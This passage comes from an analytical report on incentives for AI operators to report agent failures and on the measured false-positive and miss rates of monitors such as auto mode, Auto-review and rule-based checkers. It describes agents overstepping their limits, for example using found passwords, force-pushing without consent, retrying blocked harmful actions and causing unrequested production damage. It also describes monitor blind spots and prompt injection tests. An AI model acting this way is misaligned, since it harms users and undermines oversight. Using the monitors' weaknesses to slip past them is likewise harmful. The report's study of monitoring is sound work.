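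A discount for reporting doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the five offences are failures by AI agents, with r, H and F as before. With a monitor, the operator has three failures and reports them all, because reporting costs 11 each and silence 15 each. It loses 33 in total. Without a monitor, it has five failures, keeps quiet about all of them and expects to lose 5 × 1/5 × 30 = 30. The honest operator is 3 worse off, and it also has to pay for the monitor.

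A halting monitor can avoid this problem if it prevents enough failures. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make misconduct harder, from policing measures, which make punishment more likely, and note that many measures do both. A halting monitor does both. If only two of the five failures still happen, the operator's cost falls to 22, and the monitor is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 8, including the work lost to false positives. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode, fewer than one of the five would remain on average. The calculation assumes that the authority doesn't penalise the operator for attempts the monitor blocks.

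Operators should therefore have the strongest incentive to weaken monitors that mostly detect failures afterwards. The theory predicts that when fines rise and careful operators get no discount, operators will cut logging and later review before they cut blocking. Researchers could check for this by measuring how long companies keep their logs and how many people they assign to read them.

One remedy is to hold a company liable for offences only if it neglected a duty to monitor. The monitor's records then can't hurt a company that monitors properly. In the example, if the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, a company expects to pay twice as much without a monitor as with one, so it monitors. But the court has to know what proper monitoring is, and the company no longer pays for the harm that its business still causes. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixture, in which every company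 pays something for its employees' offences and those that neglected their duties pay more. If a company that monitors faces a fine of 20 per detected offence, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 20 = 30. The fine for a company that doesn't monitor would have to exceed 30 plus the cost of monitoring.

A duty also makes it harder for a company to pretend to monitor its employees. Under strict liability, a company does best if its employees believe they are being monitored but it doesn't pay for monitoring. In the example, only three employees then offend and the probability of detection stays at 1/5, so the company expects to pay 0.6F, less than it would with real monitoring or none. An AI operator could similarly advertise a monitor to its customers and ignore the alerts. Hiring an outside firm doesn't entirely prevent this. Arlen and Kraakman point out that the company can withhold information from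 the firm, or secretly arrange for the firm to monitor badly or cover up what it finds. In the reporting inequality, an independent monitor raises p to 0.5 only if the operator can't make such a deal.

### Choosing not to look

An operator may also be unaware of a failure because it never investigated. The Coors Brewing Company investigated and discovered that beer spilled at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would not have known about the emissions without the company's review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use this case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to introduce a model in which a firm must pay for an investigation to learn what to fix. In the model, investigating also makes the authority more likely to discover any harm that remains.

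Suppose a hidden fault will do harm worth 6, and the authority has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if not. A fine of 20 gives a firm that has investigated the right incentive, because its expected fine is 6, equal to the harm. If the repair costs 4, that firm makes it. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 3 in fines, so it prefers not to investigate, even if investigating is free. If the repair costs 8, it isn't worth making, and investigating only raises the expected fine from 3 to 6. The fine therefore discourages the firm from investigating whether or not the fault is worth fixing.

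Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting the fine according to how the authority learned of the harm. In their example, 70% of detections at firms that investigated involve a revealing document, compared with 20% at firms that did not. For a harm of 6, the authority could charge 8 when it finds such a document and 48 when it doesn't. The expected fine is then 6 whether or not the firm investigated, so a firm can't reduce it by remaining ignorant. (The article's text puts the lower fine at a third of the harm, but the equations balance only at four thirds, the figure used here.) For an AI operator, the document would be the monitor's log. The operator would pay less if the authority learned of a failure from the log than from a victim.

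They also propose an extra fine for harms that the firm would have fixed had it known about them. This reverses a common principle of criminal law, which punishes people more severely if they knew. An AI operator would pay extra for a data leak that a simple deny rule would have prevented, on the grounds that it should have looked. The authority would have to know roughly what the repair would have cost, which may be easier for a missing deny rule than for a flaw in a model's training.

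They also consider discounts for disclosure, but warn that a firm may disclose minor harms to draw attention away from serious ones. The more general version of Kaplow and Shavell's model partly addresses this problem. In that version, the authority is most likely to examine people who report nothing, less likely to examine those who admit to minor harm, and never examines those who admit to the worst harm. An AI authority that followed this principle would keep inspecting operators that report only minor incidents.

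If these arguments are right, protecting the results of self-audits should lead to more audits and less harm, as long as firms still have a reason to prevent harm. Guerrero and Innes tested this with American data on toxic pollution from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept audit results confidential or granted limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. The benefit of confidentiality is notable because Arlen and Kraakman had argued that it would also hide evidence against guilty employees, and that it would work only with enormous fines for firms caught by other means.

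McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes a similar reluctance at AI companies. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI. He argues that companies avoid writing detailed accounts of such harms because people who sue them could obtain the documents. Many collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws instead. He bases this on conversations with companies, researchers and governments and doesn't count how many companies behave this way, so his account shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. He recommends that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That would help the company fix its own product but wouldn't inform other operators with the same fault.

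### Too many reports

Too many reports can also be a problem, as they have been for banks in the United States. Banks must report transactions that might be money laundering, and the government fines them if they fail to report one that later proves criminal, but not if they report an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how high fines can lead banks to file so many reports that the government learns less from them.

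The working-paper version, Takáts (2006), lists five assumptions. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows. The government punishes the bank only for failing to report. The bank can never be certain whether a transaction is criminal. It has to monitor transactions before it can report them. Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided whether to report. Under these assumptions, a bank that fears a large fine also reports transactions that it considers probably innocent. If it reports everything, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

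Suppose an AI operator has 1,000 unusual events, ten of them serious failures, and its monitor correctly classifies 90% of the serious failures and 90% of the harmless events. The monitor flags nine serious failures and 99 harmless events. Filing a report costs the operator 0.01 and brings no penalty or halt. The authority discovers 30% of the serious failures that the operator doesn't report, and fines the operator for each one. One of the 892 unflagged events is serious. If the fine is 20, leaving out an unflagged event costs the operator 0.0067 on average, which is less than the cost of filing, so it reports only the 108 flagged events. If the fine is 40, the average cost rises to 0.013, and the operator reports all 1,000 events. If the authority can investigate only 108 reports, it would find nine serious failures in the first case. In the second, it would have to pick reports at random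 and would find about one.

Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of 0.01 would be enough to make the operator selective again. Halting the system after every report acts like a very large fee. If each report cost the operator 10, it would not report even the flagged events, because omitting one costs it only 0.75 on average. We should therefore expect operators to report too much when a report costs them almost nothing, and too little when it stops their system.

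Takáts also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those more intensively anyway and the bank is an honest informant that doesn't need deterring. This conclusion is hard to apply to AI operators, because they report their own failures. A lower fine would make them more selective about what they report, but it would also give them less reason to prevent failures. A monitor's log can also weaken two of his assumptions, because the operator can send the monitor's risk score with the evidence behind it, and the authority can later check what the operator knew. If reports came with honest scores, the authority could find nine serious failures by investigating the 108 most suspicious reports, even if the operator had filed all 1,000.

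The model predicts that higher fines will lead to more reports, but that a smaller share of them will reveal a real crime. Takáts found that American fines and reports had both increased while money-laundering prosecutions had declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. This fits the prediction, but other changes in enforcement could also have reduced prosecutions. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. So more pressure from an authority doesn't always make reports less informative. Inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for missing reports punishes only omissions.

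### When the count becomes a target

Managers can create similar distortions inside a company. Takáts cites an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that a single measure of performance may not motivate people to do two tasks well. A monitoring team has two tasks, catching harmful actions and letting harmless ones through, and a count of stops or incidents doesn't directly measure how well it does either.

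If the team's target is a high number of stops, the easiest way to meet it is to stop more harmless actions. In the earlier example with a million actions, the stricter setting produces 21 times as many stops, but only ten of the extra stops are correct. If the target is a low number of incidents, the team can lower the count without improving the agents' behavior by exempting half of all actions from checking or by recording failures as bugs.

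Checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through would reveal such tricks, but it would take a huge amount of work because only about one in 59,000 of those actions is a missed failure at the laxer setting. With less work, an auditor could insert known harmful actions into a test environment and count how many the monitor stops, as long as the team can't tell the tests from real work. If targets distort the figures, a team's incident count should fall after it receives a target, while its score on these hidden tests stays the same or gets worse.

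### Uncertain penalties, divided companies and unrecognised failures

All of these models assume that the operator knows the penalties it is comparing, but in practice it may not know whether the authority will accept its report. Suppose the monitor has already halted the system, so that silence costs 6 on average and an accepted report costs 1. If the authority rejects the report as late or incomplete, the operator pays the full 20. Reporting is then better only if the chance of rejection is below about 26%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 policy, as Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, offered its largest discount only to firms that disclosed a violation within ten days and corrected it within 60. It excluded violations that might cause serious harm, so under a similar policy an operator could not count on a discount for reporting a grave failure.

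The authority also doesn't control every cost, because customers may sue once they learn of a failure, whether the operator reported it or someone else discovered it. In the same example, silence becomes cheaper again if lawsuits cost more than about 7, even though the authority charges only 1. This supports McGregor's concern about lawsuits and means that a safe harbour covering only official penalties may not change an operator's decision.

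The models also treat the company as a single decision-maker. Reporting might save the company 5 but deprive the manager who approved the agent of a promotion. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers bear much of the burden of monitoring but don't directly pay the company's penalties. They argue that this makes every liability rule less effective but doesn't change which rule is best. The law doesn't always coordinate the company's incentives with its employees'. Angelucci and Han note that schemes for companies that report often protect the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees who report are rare and don't treat the company's penalty systematically.

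Employees can also make it riskier for a company to stay silent. If ten people know about a failure and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authority, the probability that at least one does is about 40%. That is above the 37% break-even point in the original example, so the company should report first. The theory therefore predicts more self-reports where employees have safe ways to speak up, and from larger teams. But a company that understands this may let fewer people see the monitor's log.

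Finally, an operator can only report a failure that it recognises. Kaplow and Shavell mention firms that don't know a chemical they use is a regulated toxic substance. With AI agents, the operator may be unsure what the user wanted, as in the case of the remote branches. An operator that sincerely believes the agent did what the user asked won't report a failure, however large the discount. A large fine for such omissions would push the operator towards reporting every deletion, as in Takáts's model. Asking the user would settle the question, but it would also reveal that something may have gone wrong, so an operator that prefers silence has a reason not to ask.

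## Measured error rates of monitors on AI agents

An operator can report only the failures it knows about, and its monitor is one of the main ways it learns of them. Developers measure a monitor's false positive rate by running it on actions they believe are harmless, and its miss rate by running it on actions they know are harmful. Ordinary work produces thousands of harmless actions a day, but harmful ones are so rare that developers save up the few real cases or write artificial ones. The two error rates therefore usually come from separate collections of actions, neither of which shows how often agents take harmful actions in real use.

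### Auto mode on labelled actions

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. The first held 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work with Claude Code. The second held 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to do the user's job but went further than the user would have approved, for example by using a password it happened to find. An employee had refused each of these actions or a later review had flagged it. The third held 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

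The stricter setting in the earlier worked example was the first stage of this classifier alone, which blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The laxer setting used both stages, which differ only in their final instruction. The first stage has to answer immediately in a single token (a word or part of a word), while the second can reason about what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. That reasoning cut false positives to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Of the 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage flagged about 850 and the second cleared about 810 of those. The second stage adds little computation because most actions never reach it, and the model can reuse almost all of its earlier computation on those that do.

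The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can clear a harmful action by mistake but can't catch one that the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only raise the miss rate. Among the 52 overeager actions, it cleared five or six that the first stage had caught. On the artificial data leaks, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Anthropic also varied what the classifier could read. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it could read the agent's own prose and the output of commands. It missed the fewest when it received only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The low false positive rate therefore depends largely on the user's messages, which are also involved in most of the classifier's mistakes about harmful actions.

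### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means nine misses. If the 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 30%, using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. In the earlier worked example, with 100 harmful actions per million, the monitor might therefore miss between 9 and 30 of them. The false positive rate is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 actions, and its interval runs from 0.3% to 0.5%.

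The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The estimate that the stricter setting is better once a miss is about 7,800 times as bad as a false positive depends on the five or six cases that the second stage cleared. If it had cleared three, the threshold would have been about 14,000, and if it had cleared eight, about 5,300.

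The 52 cases weren't a random sample either. People had noticed all of them, and a classifier may do worse on actions that people overlook. Anthropic also tuned the first stage and compared the different inputs on these same 52 cases, so the published miss rates are probably lower than they would be on new cases. The false positive rate is uncertain too, though less so, because Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the company established that the ordinary actions were harmless. If some of the roughly 40 that the classifier blocked should have been blocked, the true false positive rate is below 0.4%.

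### Consent, and the price of a denial

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

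A longer list of dangerous commands would prevent few of these misses, because the classifier already identified the commands as dangerous. A stricter test of consent would catch more of them, but it would also block the agent whenever a user intended a force-push without explicitly saying so. For a few kinds of action, an operator can avoid this problem with a rule that always blocks them.

When a monitor denies one action and lets the agent continue, a false positive does little harm, but after a correct denial the agent may try the same harmful action again. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens with four small open models and 1,839 blocked database writes, all of which would still have been unsafe on a second attempt. The models tried again in 48.2% of cases when the notice reported only that the record's version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the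 record. They tried again in 1.6% of cases when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. Their guard would have checked every retry, so a bad notice mostly meant extra checks. Retries are riskier with a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions. If its errors were independent, a harmful action would have about a 31% chance of getting through in two attempts. Giving a clear reason for each denial and limiting repeated denials are therefore both safety measures.

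### Auto-review and the meaning of an approval rate

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published figures for OpenAI's Auto-review, which then used a version of GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning. To measure how much the reviewer would obstruct users, they tested it on a sample of actions from OpenAI staff that had needed permission to leave the sandbox and that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them.

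The other 0.9% is the false positive rate only if every action in the sample was harmless. Users had approved them all, but Trębacz and colleagues list tired or inexpert approvals among their reasons for building Auto-review, so some of the refused actions may have been harmful. The false positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%. A high approval rate also isn't a sign of good judgment, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

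The earlier snapshot of 10,000 actions also doesn't show whether the denials were correct. The reviewer stopped between none and about 1% of harmless requests, depending on how many of its seven denials were wrong. The gain in convenience is clearer, because users faced three interruptions under Auto-review instead of the 720 they would have faced under manual approval.

The snapshot puts a rough upper limit on the base rate. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. If it denies real ones at the same rate, and all seven of its denials were right, then about 7.8 of the 720 requests were harmful, or just over 1%. That is about 8 in 10,000 of all actions, not counting any harm inside the sandbox. The worked example assumed 1 in 10,000, which is within this limit but may be several times too low.

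The artificial overeager cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. They don't report the number of cases, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a confidence interval for the 9.7% miss rate.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on prompt injection, in which hostile text in a file or web page gives the agent instructions. The miss rate depended on what counted as harm. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to the researchers, the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and they often agreed, so some of the recorded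 misses are disagreements with the test's labels. A third test, which gave 96.1%, was easier in a different way because it counted a whole sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of them, even a harmless one.

The miss rates of OpenAI's Auto-review (9.7%) and Anthropic's auto mode (17%) don't show which monitor is better. Auto-review's rate comes from artificial cases, while the 17% comes from real ones, and auto mode missed only 5.7% of artificial data leaks. The interval around the 17% is also wide enough to include 9.7%.

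### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic has since published results from two outside companies. It reports that one of them, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, shared some of the successful ones, and then tested the strengthened classifier on others it had kept back. In that test, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

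Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the strengthened classifier, which weakens the improvement on unseen attacks as evidence. A monitor can miss fewer attacks because its judgment has improved or because it blocks more of everything. Anthropic says that it mainly gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, which should help with both kinds of error. The 0.4% false positive rate from March and the 17% miss rate both describe an older classifier on an older model. The newer miss rates, including the 11% from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, all come from dangerous situations staged for testing.

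The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 0.4%. However, ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is nearer 4%.

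More importantly, the result is little evidence of how well auto mode's monitor works, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average with no safeguards at all, which left the monitor almost nothing to stop. Without safeguards, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, but the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI counted the share of harmful requests that the reviewer denied once it had received them, while Trajectory Labs counted harm from any action, including those that never went to the reviewer. The second measure matters more to customers. However, a competitor paid for the Trajectory Labs test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

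### Fixed rules on recorded runs

Academic researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic, so they replay public recordings of agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports from such replays that formal monitors fire on 29.3% of harmless runs. Zheng and colleagues cite this figure as a measure of the drawbacks of enforcement, but the original paper gives a more specific explanation for it.

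They wrote five general rules in a logical language that can refer to earlier events. One rule allows a destructive action only after an approval. They checked the rules against recordings from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which agents handle email, banking, travel and office chat, and some of the texts they read contain hostile instructions. At least one rule fired in 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%, with an interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. The rules also fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 runs in which an attack succeeded, or 70.1%.

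Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false positives more to the recordings than to the rules' logic. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved payments applied to all payments. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired in 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom pay or send anything, the rules caught 16.5% of successful attacks and fired in 11.1% of harmless runs. A company that records its approvals could expect fewer false positives from the same rules. Kekatos and colleagues consider the present version suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

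The 29.3% figure is a share of runs, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of actions. If a monitor wrongly stopped 0.4% of actions and its errors were independent, it would wrongly stop at least one action in 29.3% of runs with about 87 checked actions each. So the gap between the two monitors is smaller than it looks, though still large if the runs are short.

A rule-based monitor can do much better when its rules look for specific patterns. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that searches each command for 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as attempts to read password files. The monitor blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless commands, or 1.2%. With only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%. The attacks were also versions of documented techniques in the categories the patterns cover, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the monitor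 may miss new variants.

All six false positives occurred because legitimate database queries used the word OR to combine conditions, as attacks on databases often do. These errors cluster, as discussed earlier for long sessions, because an analyst whose agent writes such queries all day would encounter false positives constantly. A single fault is also easier to fix than scattered errors, since an administrator can make an exception for one trusted database tool.

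### Predicting that a run will fail

Some monitors try to predict when an agent will fail its task, so that the operator can stop the run early and save money. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built one from a map of which kinds of action usually follow which. They tested it on recordings of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. The monitor raises an alarm if the agent keeps cycling through the same kinds of action, which happened on average about a third of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail.

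These figures are less impressive given that 84.3% of the runs failed. Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run would score slightly higher on F1, which combines precision with the share of failures caught. Their figures also imply a false positive rate of about 84%. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 fail and the monitor flags 805 of those. A precision of 85.9% means it flags about 937 runs in total, so it also flags 132 of the 157 successful runs. If an operator's agents failed in only 5% of runs and the monitor flagged the same proportions of failed and successful runs, its precision would drop to under 6%.

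When runs are a quarter complete, the monitor's measurements rank a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could use that ranking to decide which runs to look at first, but stopping runs automatically would require much greater accuracy.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported success of such monitors comes from patterns that can be detected without understanding the run. For example, failing runs tend to be longer, so a monitor can score well by counting steps. Other monitors are meant to identify the step at which a run went wrong. A rule that always picked the last step matched the labels for this task 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step the researchers could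 confirm by replaying the run. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using these monitors to rank runs for review, because their precision stays low when failures are rare.

### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late to save the run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this on simulated robot arms, where they could retry from any point in a run, which is usually impossible after a real failure. They saved the simulation's state every few steps, restored each saved state several times, and counted how often the robot could still finish its task in the time left.

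In one set of 481 attempts by a robot, 66 failed. Only 14 of the 66 passed through a saved state from which the robot, carrying on as before, had at least a 50% chance of success by a cautious estimate. In those 14 failures, the last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220, and every monitor gave most of its alarms after it. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of all the failures, but on average not until step 133. Alarms at random times would often have been late too, because the last such state came so early.

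What the robot can do after an alarm matters as much as when the alarm sounds. The researchers added a simple scripted manoeuvre in which the arm pauses, lets go and pulls back before trying again. With this addition, 34 of the 66 failures had a point from which one of the two options offered at least an even chance of success. The manoeuvre brought no such gain with a second set of tasks and a different robot model, and it did harm in some weaker versions of the first robot.

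Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated how many false alarms an operator could tolerate if every alarm stopped the attempt and started a new one. They measured costs in resets, with one reset as the unit, and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset in time. Stopping a doomed attempt at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09. Since the monitor catches 88% of failures, the average saving per failure is about 0.08. A false alarm wastes a reset and then requires a fresh attempt, which costs about 1.24 altogether. With failures in 13.7% of attempts, the stops break even when the false alarm rate f satisfies

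0.863 × f × 1.24 = 0.137 × 0.08,

so f is about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, and the operator would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognised every doomed attempt at the first step could afford a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main sets of tasks.

All the failures in these simulations came from running out of time, so a correct stop saved only time. The 1% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a very different case, such as a coding agent about to delete a production database. In both cases, though, the value of a correct stop depends on how much harm is still to come. A milder response to alarms can also avoid part of the damage from false ones. Using the same alarms to trigger the scripted manoeuvre instead of a reset reduced the extra damage by a factor of 3 to 13. Auto mode's single retry works on the same principle.

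Their results also show that a threshold set on some tasks may not work as well on others. For another monitor, which reads the robot model's internal activity, the researchers used one group of tasks to choose a threshold that would raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. On new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts. It still ranked attempts by risk well, but the same score no longer indicated the same level of risk. An operator who tunes a monitor on past work may also see the false alarm rate rise when its agents are given new kinds of work, and would need to measure the rate again.

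*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives a similar calculation for monitors that watch the training of a language model. The best monitor caught 41% of the failing training runs and raised false alarms on 20.5% of the healthy ones. If every alarm had ended its run, the monitor would have saved, on average, 20% of the computing budget of a failing run and lost 17% of the budget of a healthy one. Across the 100 failing and 200 healthy runs in the test, that equals 20 full runs saved and 34 lost.

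### The labelled tests side by side

The table gives the error rates of tests that measured harmless and harmful cases or that add to such a test.

| Who tested which monitor | Data | Sample size | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: auto mode, first stage only | Employees' actions; real overeager actions | 10,000; 52 | 8.5% of actions | 6.6% |
| Anthropic: auto mode, both stages | The same | 10,000; 52 | 0.4% of actions | 17% |
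| Anthropic: auto mode, both stages | Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic: strengthened auto mode | Artificial attacks in real sessions | Not published | Not published | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI: Auto-review | Actions that users had approved; artificial overeager actions | Not published | At most about 0.9% of reviewed actions | 9.7% |
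| Kekatos and colleagues: five general rules | AgentDojo recordings | 123 harmless runs; 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of runs | 29.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues: 22 attack patterns | Harmless commands; documented attacks | 500; 48 | 1.2% of commands | 0% |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues: lack of progress | Simulated robot tasks | 481 attempts, including those for setting the threshold | 7.25% of successful attempts | 12% |

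The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the agents, tasks and kinds of failure all differ. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) declines to compare its own monitor with others for the same reason. Comparisons within a row or between two settings of one monitor are safer.

Most of the figures also come from the monitors' developers, who chose the test cases, what counted as harmful and which results to publish. Apollo Research's figures are an exception, although Anthropic published them. The robot study is another, since it was meant to evaluate monitors rather than promote one. For auto mode and Auto-review, the two widely used products, all the evidence on false positives comes from the developers' staff, who may work differently from customers and know the tools better.

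### Auto mode in live use

Live sessions are more realistic than tests, but nobody has labelled their actions as harmful or harmless. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 contained at least one denial. Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without getting in the way, but the figure would be the same if every denial had been a mistake. If the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of actions, with independent errors, sessions of about 26 checked actions would be enough to produce that figure. If Gusto's sessions typically had 100 checked actions, the denial rate would be only about 0.1% per action. To learn whether the denials were right, Gusto would have to ask its engineers about a sample of them.

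Anthropic has tried to compare auto mode with manual approval more directly, using the graded sessions from May and June 2026 described earlier, all of which its safety pipeline had flagged. On the severity scale from 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic checked.

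The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions in one mode more often than in the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions because Claude works longer unattended in them. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and longer stretches may contain more behaviour that looks suspicious but is harmless. Anthropic could test this by publishing the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode.

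Users also don't choose the mode at random. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more work that could cause production-level harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions are longer, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong, which biases the comparison against auto mode.

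Other details could shift the result either way. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model may have been inconsistent about whether a user's click on "approve" counted as a request, which would affect only the manual sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were in each group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap might be chance.

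The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, because a difference of more than two and a half times at every level of severity is what we would expect if the classifier were preventing harm. But it doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevents. To measure that, Anthropic could randomly assign the mode to users who have no preference and grade a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

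## Experiments on how people respond to frequent stops and false alarms

Anthropic has also compared its classifier directly with people who approve commands by hand. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

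The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. That means both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Testers blocked only 5% of those 116 commands, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

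With 1,053 testers, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the design may exaggerate it. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read prompts more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about the same as these testers did, and Anthropic published no figure for how many harmless commands they refused, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6% reflects judgment.

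The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by choosing at random when the command appeared, but it doesn't say whether it chose the timing that way.

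### Prompts in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading, and notes that the same users approve only 61% of the plans that Claude proposes. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because if one prompt in a hundred concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, since a user may reject a plan just because it is clumsy.

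Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, after screening out 380 incomplete, duplicate or doubtful submissions. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions, with 61% often approving some type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

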